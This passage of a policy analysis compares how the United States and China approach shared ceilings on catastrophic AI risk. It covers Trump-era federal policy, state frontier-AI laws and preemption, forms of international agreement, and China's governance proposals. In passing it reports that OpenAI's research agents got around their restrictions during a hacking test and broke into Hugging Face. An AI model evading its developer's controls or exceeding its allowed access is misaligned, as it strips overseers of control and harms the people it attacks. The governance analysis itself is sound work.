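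### "Globalist" regulation and the "bad elements"

On 22 September, a week before the Accord, Trump used his speech at the UN General Assembly to reject what he called a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI. The same day, 20 countries, including Canada and Germany, asked UN members to explore an international institution that would set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when models cross capability thresholds. Karadeglija (2026) reported both in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*. This was a clearer refusal than the one in Paris, because this time other countries had put forward a proposal that included thresholds.

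Trump returned to the subject on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. According to A News, he called the technology "almost completely good" but admitted "some bad elements" that "we have to be very careful in managing". A News also quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI". Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* has the same wording, but IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which worked from White House pool reports, has "robust" instead of "globalist".

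The difference matters because a president who opposes "globalist" rules, unlike one who opposes "robust" rules, could still accept strict American ones. "Globalist" is more likely to be right, since two outlets report that wording and Trump had used the word at the UN. But the rest of the sentence, about "anything to control or stifle SI", is broad enough to cover domestic rules too. IANS found no new action or rule in the excerpts, so the speech is weak evidence either way.

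The Trump administration signs international AI texts that encourage development and has avoided ones that might constrain it. In June the United States and 34 other signatories, including the EU, backed a declaration on AI opportunity, as The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reported. The text, published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan as *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, is about innovation, fair competition and secure supplies of goods such as minerals and chips. In September innovation ministers from the G20, including China's, agreed on pro-innovation policy under American leadership, according to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026). The administration has also agreed to talks with Beijing about AI incidents, which need not involve a limit.

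### The race argument

The administration's case for this policy depends on three premises: that regulation slows AI development, that slower development lets China take the lead, and that losing the lead is more dangerous than whatever the regulation would have prevented.

Trump stated the first premise in a December 2025 order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), where he called Biden's policy an "attempt to paralyze this industry". There is little sign that it did so, since American companies kept their lead through the 15 months in which Biden's order was in force. The Action Plan itself lists a lack of clear governance and risk standards among the reasons hospitals and other important sectors adopt AI slowly, so some rules might speed up the use of AI.

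A defender of the administration could answer that the reporting duty was only a first step, and that the plan's objection is to the regime that would have followed. This is fair, but it means the strength of the premise depends on the kind of rule. A 30-day review takes about a seventh of the seven-month lead that Finke estimates, and it delays a release without stopping the company from training its next model. A cap on training would slow development directly. The premise is therefore a strong argument against caps but a fairly weak one against testing, which may be why the administration could accept a short review.

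The second premise is a reason not to slow down alone, so it would not apply if China accepted the same ceiling and both countries slowed down. For this reason, *Tech insiders are building bunkers*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, urged Trump and Xi Jinping to sign a treaty.

A shared cap on AI capability would erase the American lead even if both countries complied. This is a stronger objection than the usual one, that China might cheat. Suppose both countries cap capability at a level that American models reach in January. Chinese models, seven months behind, would reach it in August, and the lead would be gone. The leader gives up more than the follower under a common cap, so American reluctance is not irrational. Washington could more easily accept a ceiling on risk rather than capability, because a company with better safeguards could keep developing more capable models.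 But that ceiling would be harder to verify, because inspectors would have to judge the safeguards.

The argument depends most on the third premise. Trump's foreword to the Action Plan calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a matter of national security. The worry is understandable when models can find and exploit software flaws, since a rival with a better model could use it against American power grids or banks. But a model that escapes human control is dangerous whichever country built it, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were American. The treaty advocates add that competition makes losing control more likely.

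One can argue, however, that a lead gives developers time for safety work. A company seven months ahead can spend three months on safety and stay in front, while companies running level cannot. If China led, Washington would also have no say over how carefully the leading developers worked. This seems to be the best safety argument for American leadership, but it holds only if developers use the lead for safety work, which the federal government does not require. An expert quoted in an annotated edition of the plan from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) also points out that public talk of "dominance" may frighten the allies the plan is meant to win as customers.

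Nobody can measure well the danger of a Chinese lead or of losing control of AI, so the third premise remains a judgment. Executive Order 14179 makes dominance the goal without weighing it against the chance of a catastrophe. Someone who thinks a Chinese lead is very dangerous and loss of control is unlikely will find the whole argument convincing, but someone with the opposite estimates would conclude from the same reasoning that the US should slow down.

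### Denial, tolerance or sovereignty

Trump's "Hoax" remark comes close to denying one catastrophic risk, an AI takeover. His administration's documents do not go that far. The Action Plan proposes research on controlling AI, and a national security memorandum of 5 June 2026 requires that the systems agencies adopt be "steerable, and controllable", as the Congressional Research Service notes. Neither Trump nor his administration denies the risks from weapons and cyberattacks. The June directive is better evidence of this than any speech, because the government disrupted a major American company's business over a danger it evidently took seriously.

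The administration objects to binding limits at home as well as to international authority. It has removed the reporting duty, made review voluntary and tried to stop states from writing stricter laws.

The US position is best described as accepting more risk in exchange for speed, though nobody has stated how much more. Officials reserve the right to intervene when a particular model alarms them, and they have done so mainly over hacking. Their tolerance for hacking risk, at least, probably fell between 2025 and the summer of 2026. The United States also refuses to let other governments decide how much risk it should accept.

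Of the two objections to a shared ceiling, the one to foreign authority may be easier to get around. Washington and Beijing could each apply the same limit to their own companies without an international body overseeing them. But the United States would need a limit of its own, and so far it has only a classified test and a president who can intervene.

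## US preemption of state AI laws and whether US promises can bind

California, New York and Illinois have gone further than the federal government. Each has passed a law that defines catastrophic harm from AI in numbers and requires the largest developers to plan for it. The Trump administration wants to displace state AI laws through preemption, the rule that a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. Congress decides how much to preempt. It can bar states from adding to a federal rule, or set a minimum (a "floor") and let stricter state laws stand.

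Foreign governments have a reason to follow this dispute. If China were considering holding its companies to a shared ceiling in return for an American promise to do the same, it would want a credible commitment, meaning a promise that would be difficult or damaging for the United States to break. A law that courts enforce is more credible than a presidential policy because it lasts until a legislature repeals it, while a president can drop a policy quickly. At present, the main American laws of that kind on catastrophic AI risk are state laws.

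### What the states count as a catastrophe

California acted first with SB 53, in force since January 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to change it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois' SB 315 passed the state House 110 to 0 and the state Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The governor signed it on 6 July, according to Digital Policy Alert. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

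The three definitions of catastrophic risk are virtually identical, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. Each covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

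- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

An attack that seriously injured 51 people would qualify even if it killed nobody. A thousand unconnected thefts of $2 million each would fall short because no single incident would reach $1 billion. The figure of 50 has no obvious scientific basis, and an earlier draft of SB 53 used 100, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

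The three acts differ more in the duties they impose than in their definitions. The table draws on AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* for the text of SB 53, and on the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
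| Catastrophic harm | Over 50 dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Same | Same |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Registration with the state | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

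### A harm figure without a probability

None of the laws states how likely such an incident is allowed to be. The words "foreseeable and material" suggest that a remote possibility doesn't count, but one developer could take "material" to mean a 1 in 100 chance per year and another 1 in 100,000. The figures in these laws are still the closest US law comes to a stated threshold, since the federal government's only threshold for frontier models is a classified score for hacking ability.

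The laws also don't forbid a model that poses a catastrophic risk. They require a large developer to publish a framework that sets out the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities and what it does about them, and then to follow that framework. A large developer is one with yearly revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. If a company writes that it will halt development at a certain point, as the Seoul signatories promised to do in extreme cases, the state can fine it for continuing. But a company can write a weak framework, and it can weaken a strong one if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. A fine of $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of a large developer's yearly revenue.

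New York came closest to setting a real ceiling. A bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This standard was not numerical either, but a court, rather than the company, would have ultimately decided what was unreasonable. Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and the amended act has no such ban. The final version also lacks the independent audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois included both, although its auditors will check whether a company has obeyed the law, not whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

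The break-in at Hugging Face was far too small to count as a catastrophe under any of the three laws. It is less clear whether OpenAI had to report it. The laws list four kinds of "critical safety incident", and three of them require death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The other covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents got around their restrictions during a test of hacking rather than deception, but a lawyer could dispute whether they deceived OpenAI and whether they demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI went public within a day of tracing the attack, so the question had little practical importance.

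The state laws are better designed for the stage at which that attack happened. All three require large developers to assess catastrophic risk from models they use only internally and send the state a summary, normally every three months.

### The attempts to displace state law

Republicans in Congress tried to stop the states before any of these laws existed. Their 2025 budget bill contained a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Republicans were circulating new preemption language by November (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025), but Congress did not pass that either.

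Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. An executive order cannot override state law by itself, so this one directed the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), responded that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

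The courts have not settled the matter. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which mainly addressed discrimination in decisions such as hiring. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the act with a milder one. The suits may have contributed to that change, and if so, the administration got much of what it wanted without winning in court.

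In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's is preempted "to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". EPIC denies that the agency has this power. Even if it does, the theory would be weaker against state frontier AI laws, because the federal government has no mandatory scheme on catastrophic AI risk for them to conflict with.

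That leaves Congress, which the White House asked in March for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In June the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft that would preempt state laws for three years, and one safety group criticised it for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They introduced a version in July as the FRONTIER Act. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the three state laws.

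### What the midterms changed

In November 2026 Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would turn the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause into a floor, so that state laws more protective than the bill would survive. The new version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

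Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concluded the morning after the election that strong AI legislation was now much more likely. Some lawmakers' proposals would go well beyond disclosure. Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has called for enforceable federal standards and independent audits before release, according to the National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes bipartisan support for ideas ranging from mandatory kill switches to a ban on superintelligence, which would be a red line.

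But that outcome is still some way from likely. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, four more than the Democrats have. Trump can also veto bills until January 2029. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, and the Democrats would be 11 votes short in the Senate and about 31 short in the House. The executive order and its litigation task force also remain in place after the election (Jones Walker, *AI After The Midterms*, 2026).

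The state laws will probably survive, and Washington will probably add little to them for two years, because Democrats can block a bill that removes state rules and Trump can block one that adds federal rules he dislikes. The EU has nonetheless renewed its push for a global AI pact since the election, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

### Four ways to make an international promise

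If an American president agreed to a shared ceiling, the agreement's legal form would affect how long it lasted. The United States has four main options.

| Form | Who must approve it | Binding in international law | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | President and two-thirds of senators voting | Yes | Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty: in force from 1972, left in 2002 |
| Congressional-executive agreement | President and a majority in both chambers | Yes | North American trade agreement, in force since 2020 |
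| Executive agreement | President alone | Yes | Paris climate agreement: joined in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021, left again in 2026 |
| Political commitment | President or officials | No | Iran nuclear deal: agreed in 2015, left in 2018 |

A political commitment is the easiest kind of promise to make and to abandon. The summit declarations from Bletchley to New Delhi are all political commitments. An executive agreement is legally binding, but if a president can make it without Congress, a later president can usually end it the same way, after giving any notice the agreement requires.

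A treaty is hard to pass, but a president may still be able to end it alone. With 56 Democratic senators, a treaty would need at least 11 other votes if every senator took part. The Constitution does not specify who can end a treaty, and presidents have repeatedly done so without asking the Senate. George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty that way. In 2023 Congress passed a law to stop presidents from leaving NATO on their own, though no court has tested it.

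The domestic law that Congress passes to carry out an agreement stays in force even if a president leaves the agreement. After the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, Congress made it a federal crime to produce or use chemical weapons, and this would remain a crime if a president left the convention. By the same logic, an AI treaty would be most credible if a federal statute set the same limit and gave courts the power to enforce it.

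Biden's Executive Order 14110 had no such protection. Trump revoked it on his first day in office, without needing a vote or a notice period. It was a domestic order, not a promise to other countries, but a foreign government that relied on its reporting duty in 2024 would have lost it that day. The institute that tested models under Biden survived, but it has changed its name twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026).

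All four routes also need a willing president. Congress can pass its own limits if it has the votes, but it cannot negotiate with China or the EU.

### Does preemption make US promises less credible?

Preempting state AI laws would arguably give other governments less information and less reason to trust an American promise of a ceiling. Without those laws, the promise would rest only on the president's continued support. The state laws don't depend on who is president, and they make companies publish frameworks that officials in Beijing or Brussels can read, whereas the federal tests are classified.

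This argument is right about the 2025 moratorium, which would have removed state rules without replacing them. But the loss would be modest, because the state laws do little to support a ceiling. They set no maximum risk, impose small fines, and let companies choose their own thresholds.

Supporters of preemption can reply that foreign governments have to deal with Washington. The Constitution bars states from making treaties, and California could amend SB 53 next year whatever a president had promised. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argues for a "harmonized national approach". He is concerned about the cost to companies of following different rules in different states. That complaint is weak for the three frontier laws, which are nearly identical, but the case for a single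 authority is stronger for promises to other countries. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker in Utah who opposes broad preemption, would still leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. California's own law preempts local rules on the same subject.

A state has caused the United States to break an international commitment before. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to reconsider the cases of 51 Mexicans who had not been told of their right to contact their consulate. President Bush told state courts to comply. Texas refused, and in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court held that the president could not force Texas to comply unless Congress passed a law. Texas executed one of the men that August.

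But the Texas case is a poor guide to a risk ceiling, because Texas did less than the United States had promised, whereas California, New York and Illinois require more of AI companies than the federal government does. If the United States promised that no model would exceed a certain risk, a stricter state limit could not break that promise. State law could still conflict with the agreement on details, for instance by requiring companies to publish test results that the agreement kept secret. Congress could preempt those requirements and leave the rest of the state law in place.

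Preemption's effect on US credibility depends mostly on what replaces the state laws. A federal statute with a real limit would be better than any state law, because it would cover the whole country and match what the president had promised abroad. The original FRONTIER Act is harder to judge. It would have been the first US federal statute on frontier risk, but it covered disclosure, audits and incident reports, and it would have stopped states from responding to new dangers in those areas for a fixed period. Fiefia said of that provision, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Trahan's floor avoids this problem because the federal government could guarantee other countries a minimum and states could only add to it.

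State law could also help an international agreement take effect if Congress stayed deadlocked. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they incorporate international standards into their frameworks, and California's Department of Technology must consider international thresholds in its annual recommendations for changing the law's definitions. If governments agreed on a threshold for dangerous models, California could start using it without new federal legislation, unless Congress had preempted SB 53 by then.

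## Development and security in China's global proposals

Even if the United States could firmly bind itself to a ceiling, China would still have to want one. Chinese leaders judge limits on AI by the principle, which they also apply in other policy areas, that a country must pursue development and security together. In the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, China asks all countries to "put equal emphasis on development and security". Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that China would balance the two, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). VOA's *US and China take different paths on super intelligence regulation* reported that in October 2026 the Communist Party leadership and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines that promote AI across industry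 and call for monitoring and emergency-response systems.

The Chinese word for security, *anquan*, also means safety, and officials use it for political threats as well as accidents. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that in September 2026 China's minister of state security named six main risks from AI, including a threat to the country's political regime.

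### When failing to develop counts as a harm

Under a simple risk ceiling, a model is acceptable if its risk is low enough, regardless of what people lose by not having it. Under the Chinese formula, that loss is also a harm. Government B in the earlier example forbade a model because of a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people, or 1,000 expected deaths a year. If the model would also save 5,000 lives a year through better medicine (again an invented number), and B gave development and security equal weight, B would have a reason to permit it.

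Under this formula, supporters of a ceiling have to show that it prevents more harm than it causes, rather than assume it is the cautious choice. Whether it does may change as models become more useful or more dangerous. Limits on computing power are hard to justify because they hold back harmless uses along with dangerous ones. A red line against an outcome such as an engineered pandemic is easier to justify because that outcome would also wreck development.

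The formula doesn't specify how much development a country should give up for a given gain in safety, so officials could cite it for almost any decision. The Trump administration's race argument doesn't specify this either. But Washington worries about losing its lead, while Beijing worries that others will stop it from catching up. The Initiative expresses Beijing's concern as a principle, that all countries "should have equal rights to develop and use AI". Under that principle, a limit that keeps poorer countries behind richer ones is unfair as well as economically harmful.

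### The 2023 Initiative

China sent its Global AI Governance Initiative to the UN Secretary-General on 23 October 2023, nine days before the Bletchley summit began (United Nations, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023). The official text contains 11 suggestions (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023).

The Chinese suggestion closest to a shared ceiling is for a system to test AI "based on AI risk levels", with "tiered and category-based management", meaning stricter treatment for more dangerous kinds of AI. Under the same suggestion, "R&D entities" should ensure that AI always remains under human control, but there is no proposal for anyone to check these developers' work or for a penalty if they fail. Another suggestion is that countries should work together against misuse by terrorists and organised criminals,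 and that major powers should be prudent with military AI.

The Initiative also opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, and the disruption of supply chains through "unilateral coercive measures", which almost certainly refers to American controls on chip exports. In its last suggestion, the Initiative supports discussions within the UN framework about an international institution to govern AI.

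### The 2025 Action Plan

Premier Li Qiang presented a longer document, the *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, at the World AI Conference on 26 July 2025, a few days after the White House published its own plan (ANSI, *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance*, 2025). The Chinese plan has 13 points (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025).

| Subject | Point | What the plan proposes |
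|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 10 | Timely assessments, a testing system, shared information about threats, emergency response |
| Tiered management | 10 | To "explore" treating AI systems by category and level |
| Standards | 8 | More work through international standards bodies, with industry helping to speed it up |
| Open source | 5 | Cross-border communities, safety guidelines for them, free flow of "non-sensitive" technology |
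| Capacity building | 12 | Help for developing countries with infrastructure, laboratories, training and data |
| United Nations | 11 | The UN as "main channel", with support for its scientific panel and global dialogue on AI |

Only point 10 of the plan is mainly about safety. Seven others mention safety or security in passing, and five never do. This count is a rough measure, because one strict point could matter more than twelve loose ones, but point 10 does not identify a capability that should trigger safeguards or a risk that would be intolerable. The word "thresholds" appears once, in point 5, where it means obstacles to innovation that countries should lower.

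The plan is also milder than the Initiative. It asks for AI to be controllable but drops the phrase "under human control", and it doesn't mention terrorists or military AI. It replaces the complaint about coercive measures with a call to "reduce and remove technology barriers". China may have wanted a text that more countries could support.

The plan's most useful idea for a ceiling is its suggestion, under capacity building, of platforms where countries recognise each other's safety assessments. Two governments would need something like this before either accepted the other's test results. The point on open source could make a ceiling harder to enforce, because once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone can copy the model and remove its safeguards, and no government can recall it. The exception for sensitive technology might cover the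 most dangerous models, but the plan does not define it.

Chinese government departments issued another plan for international AI cooperation in July 2026. Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) lists better data, access to computing power and open-source development among the plan's eight areas.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on the day it published the Action Plan. Foreign ministry official Ma Zhaoxu said WAICO would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and be open to any willing government, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*.

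On 16 July 2026, twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental body based in Shanghai and meant to ensure that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". Its objectives also include wider access to AI technologies, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). The founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia, and *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) also lists Belarus, Serbia and Cuba. Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), bringing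 the total to 37. These reports do not name the United States or any EU country as a signatory.

WAICO was not yet operating when its founders signed the agreement. The next day, the foreign ministry promised to push for an early start, according to a headline in CRI's *시진핑 주석, 인공지능이 인류의 통제 아래 있도록 해야* (2026), from the Korean service of a Chinese state broadcaster. China does not seem to have announced since then that the agreement is in force.

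WAICO is in tension with China's support for the UN as the main channel for AI governance. China Economic Review, citing the Chinese business outlet Caixin, called it a push to shape governance outside the UN system. But UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). A ceiling agreed within WAICO would leave out the American companies that lead the field.

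### What Xi said about human control

Xi has repeated the Initiative's phrase about human control in several settings. In his July 2026 speech, he said AI must always be under human control and, in the same point, urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI (Xinhua, *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance*, 2026).

At the White House on 24 September, he changed the wording slightly, saying that China and the United States had the ability and the responsibility to develop AI well and *guankong* it well, a verb that combines "manage" and "control". Lianhe Zaobao's *中美同意建立AI对话机制 官媒：面对AI挑战须并肩作战* quotes a commentary from a social media account of China's state broadcaster, which took the second half to mean guarding against misuse and loss of control. He was repeating the development-and-security formula, but this time as a duty the two countries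 shared.

Xi was more explicit on 19 November, when he told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (2026).

The words are nearly the same as in 2023, so they are weak evidence that China's position has changed. The audience did change, because the Initiative gave the duty to developers everywhere, and by November 2026 Xi was asking the American president to share it. He still did not define human control or say what should happen to a model that escapes it.

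### Liu Chong's graded levels

Liu Chong, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), makes the more practical proposal that governments agree on shared terms for AI risks and on graded levels of response instead of a fixed red line. CICIR is state-affiliated and widely regarded as part of the Ministry of State Security. Liu has also written about nuclear talks between the United States and China (Sinification, *CICIR's Liu Chong on US-China Nuclear Talks*).

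Shared terms are useful because negotiators could otherwise agree to limit "systemic risk" without noticing that they meant different things by it. In an essay published by CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, Xiao Qian suggests that the United States and China sort risks as the *International AI Safety Report* does, into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. In that report, "systemic risk" mostly means broad effects on society, such as lost jobs, but in EU law it includes loss of control and help with biological weapons. CISS and the Brookings Institution have laid some groundwork for a common vocabulary. They have held 14 dialogues since 2019, and each has published three reports on AI terms, according to *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

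Graded levels would let governments respond before they agreed on how much risk is intolerable. At a low level, one government might warn the other about a model that had evaded its developer's controls. A higher level might require a joint assessment, and the highest might require a halt to training. This fits the development-and-security formula well, because restrictions tighten only as the danger grows. However, each side can argue that an incident belongs one level lower. The scale would be a ceiling only if its top level required developers to stop.

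Liu's proposal only partly reflects official thinking. Its graded approach is close to official policy, since both the Initiative and the Action Plan call for tiered management. Its rejection of a fixed red line has no such support, because neither text takes a position on red lines. CICIR does not have a single view either. Li Yan, who directs its institute for technology and cybersecurity, argues in *中美AI博弈｜從斷鏈走向智能向善 為何需建立安全紅線？* for a multilateral framework that can "cap" the intensity of competition or draw red lines. It seems fair to treat Liu's article as an idea that officials would tolerate and might adopt, but not as a government offer.

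### Does Beijing want limits, or chips and influence?

Western readers tend to interpret these proposals in two ways. One is that Beijing fears some of the same disasters as Western scientists and wants common limits. The other is that Beijing is using governance talks to win influence and weaken American chip controls.

The best evidence of real concern comes from texts written for a Chinese audience. In November 2026 the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the China scholar Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But the article may reflect only the journal's own view, and it did not call for slowing down. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI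 Governance from China* (2026) also cites Xi's remarks on preventing loss of control. Although MIRI, an American institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has a reason to look for such signals, Xi did make the remarks.

Beijing also has selfish reasons for concern, since a government that values control so much has cause to fear software that nobody controls. The investor Kevin Xu told AFP that agents acting without oversight "would rank very high" among Beijing's worries, in Gulf News' *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks*. The same report describes a small team in California that said it had used AI to build a program that could compromise millions of accounts on WeChat, an app that much of daily life in China depends on.

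Plenty of evidence also supports the reading about chips and influence. Both the Initiative and Xi's July speech combine human control with complaints about foreign restrictions, and Hürriyet Daily News' *China's Xi says no country should dominate AI* (2026) places the speech in the context of American limits on chip exports. At the same event, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places, which should make China more popular with WAICO's likely members. When American AI executives called for a slower pace in September 2026, China Daily described their appeal as a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

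The reaction to the executives does not rule out Chinese support for a shared limit. China Daily also complained that a global safety framework without China "is not quite global", which is an objection to being left out rather than to having limits. The researcher Sun Chenghao told AFP that China fears "security" may become a tool to restrict its technological development. China could have that fear and still want protection from dangerous AI, and it could accept a limit that applied equally to American companies.

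Chinese companies' record on safety reporting is another reason to doubt how much the government wants common limits. Only five of ten leading Chinese developers reported safety test results alongside any release over the past year, according to a September 2026 column reposted by Jewish World Review. This is stronger evidence about the companies than about the government's aims abroad, but a government eager for common limits could have required such reports at home.

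China's response when it gets no concessions on chips can help distinguish the two readings. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected. Three days later Xi still asked Trump to coordinate on AI safety, and Global Times did not report that he made coordination conditional on lifting the rules. If China wanted the talks only as leverage over chips, that would have been a good moment to threaten to suspend them.

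However, China gives up little by talking. A harder test of its sincerity would be whether it accepted a limit that bound Chinese developers while the chip controls stayed in place. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the American analysts MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want export controls and open-source policy left out of the talks so that they can concentrate on shared technical dangers. If China agreed to a limit on those terms, the view that its proposals are about chips would be much weaker. A refusal would be harder to interpret, because under the development-and-security formula a sincere government could also regard the chip controls as a harm that any fair agreement has to address.

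## How China grades AI risk at home

Chinese regulators set numerical limits for AI, but these apply to chatbot output. The closest Chinese equivalent to a threshold for catastrophic risk is in a voluntary framework from a Shanghai research institute.

| Document | Status | What triggers its main duties or safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Interim measures on generative AI, 2023 | Binding | A public service that can influence opinion |
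| Amended Cybersecurity Law, 2025 | Binding | No new trigger for AI |
| Rules on human-like AI services, 2026 | Binding | A new service or many users (in the draft) |
| Policy on AI agents, 2026 | Government policy | Developing or offering agents |
| AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 to 2026 | Guidance | Graded risk levels |
| Shanghai framework, 2025 | Voluntary | A model that reaches a yellow or red line |

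### What the law requires

Under interim measures from 2023, a company that offers a generative AI service to the Chinese public must assess the service's security and register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, if the service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. A service's influence on the public is a poor guide to whether its model could help with a weapon. The measures also exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public, which would have included a Chinese equivalent of the research models behind the Hugging Face attack.

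Under standards in force since November 2025, at least 96 per cent of a chatbot's training data must count as safe, and the chatbot must refuse at least 95 per cent of test questions likely to provoke forbidden answers, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by 24.KG. Unsafe material includes subversion of state power, violence and discrimination.

Unlike the US federal government, China already requires developers to reach a minimum score before releasing a model. But a refusal rate would be a bad ceiling for catastrophic risk, because a model that refused 95 per cent of questions about making a pathogen would still answer one in twenty, and a user could get those answers by asking repeatedly.

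The other binding texts add little. In October 2025, the legislature added a clause on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. The clause supports AI development and stresses ethics and risk monitoring, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found no new legal requirements in it. The July 2026 rules on human-like services mainly concern emotional companions. They ban virtual partners for minors, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The draft of these rules would have required providers to assess security at 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, according to Baker Botts' *China's Draft Regulations On Human-Like AI* (2026). A dangerous model with few users would not reach either threshold.

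### The AI Safety Governance Framework

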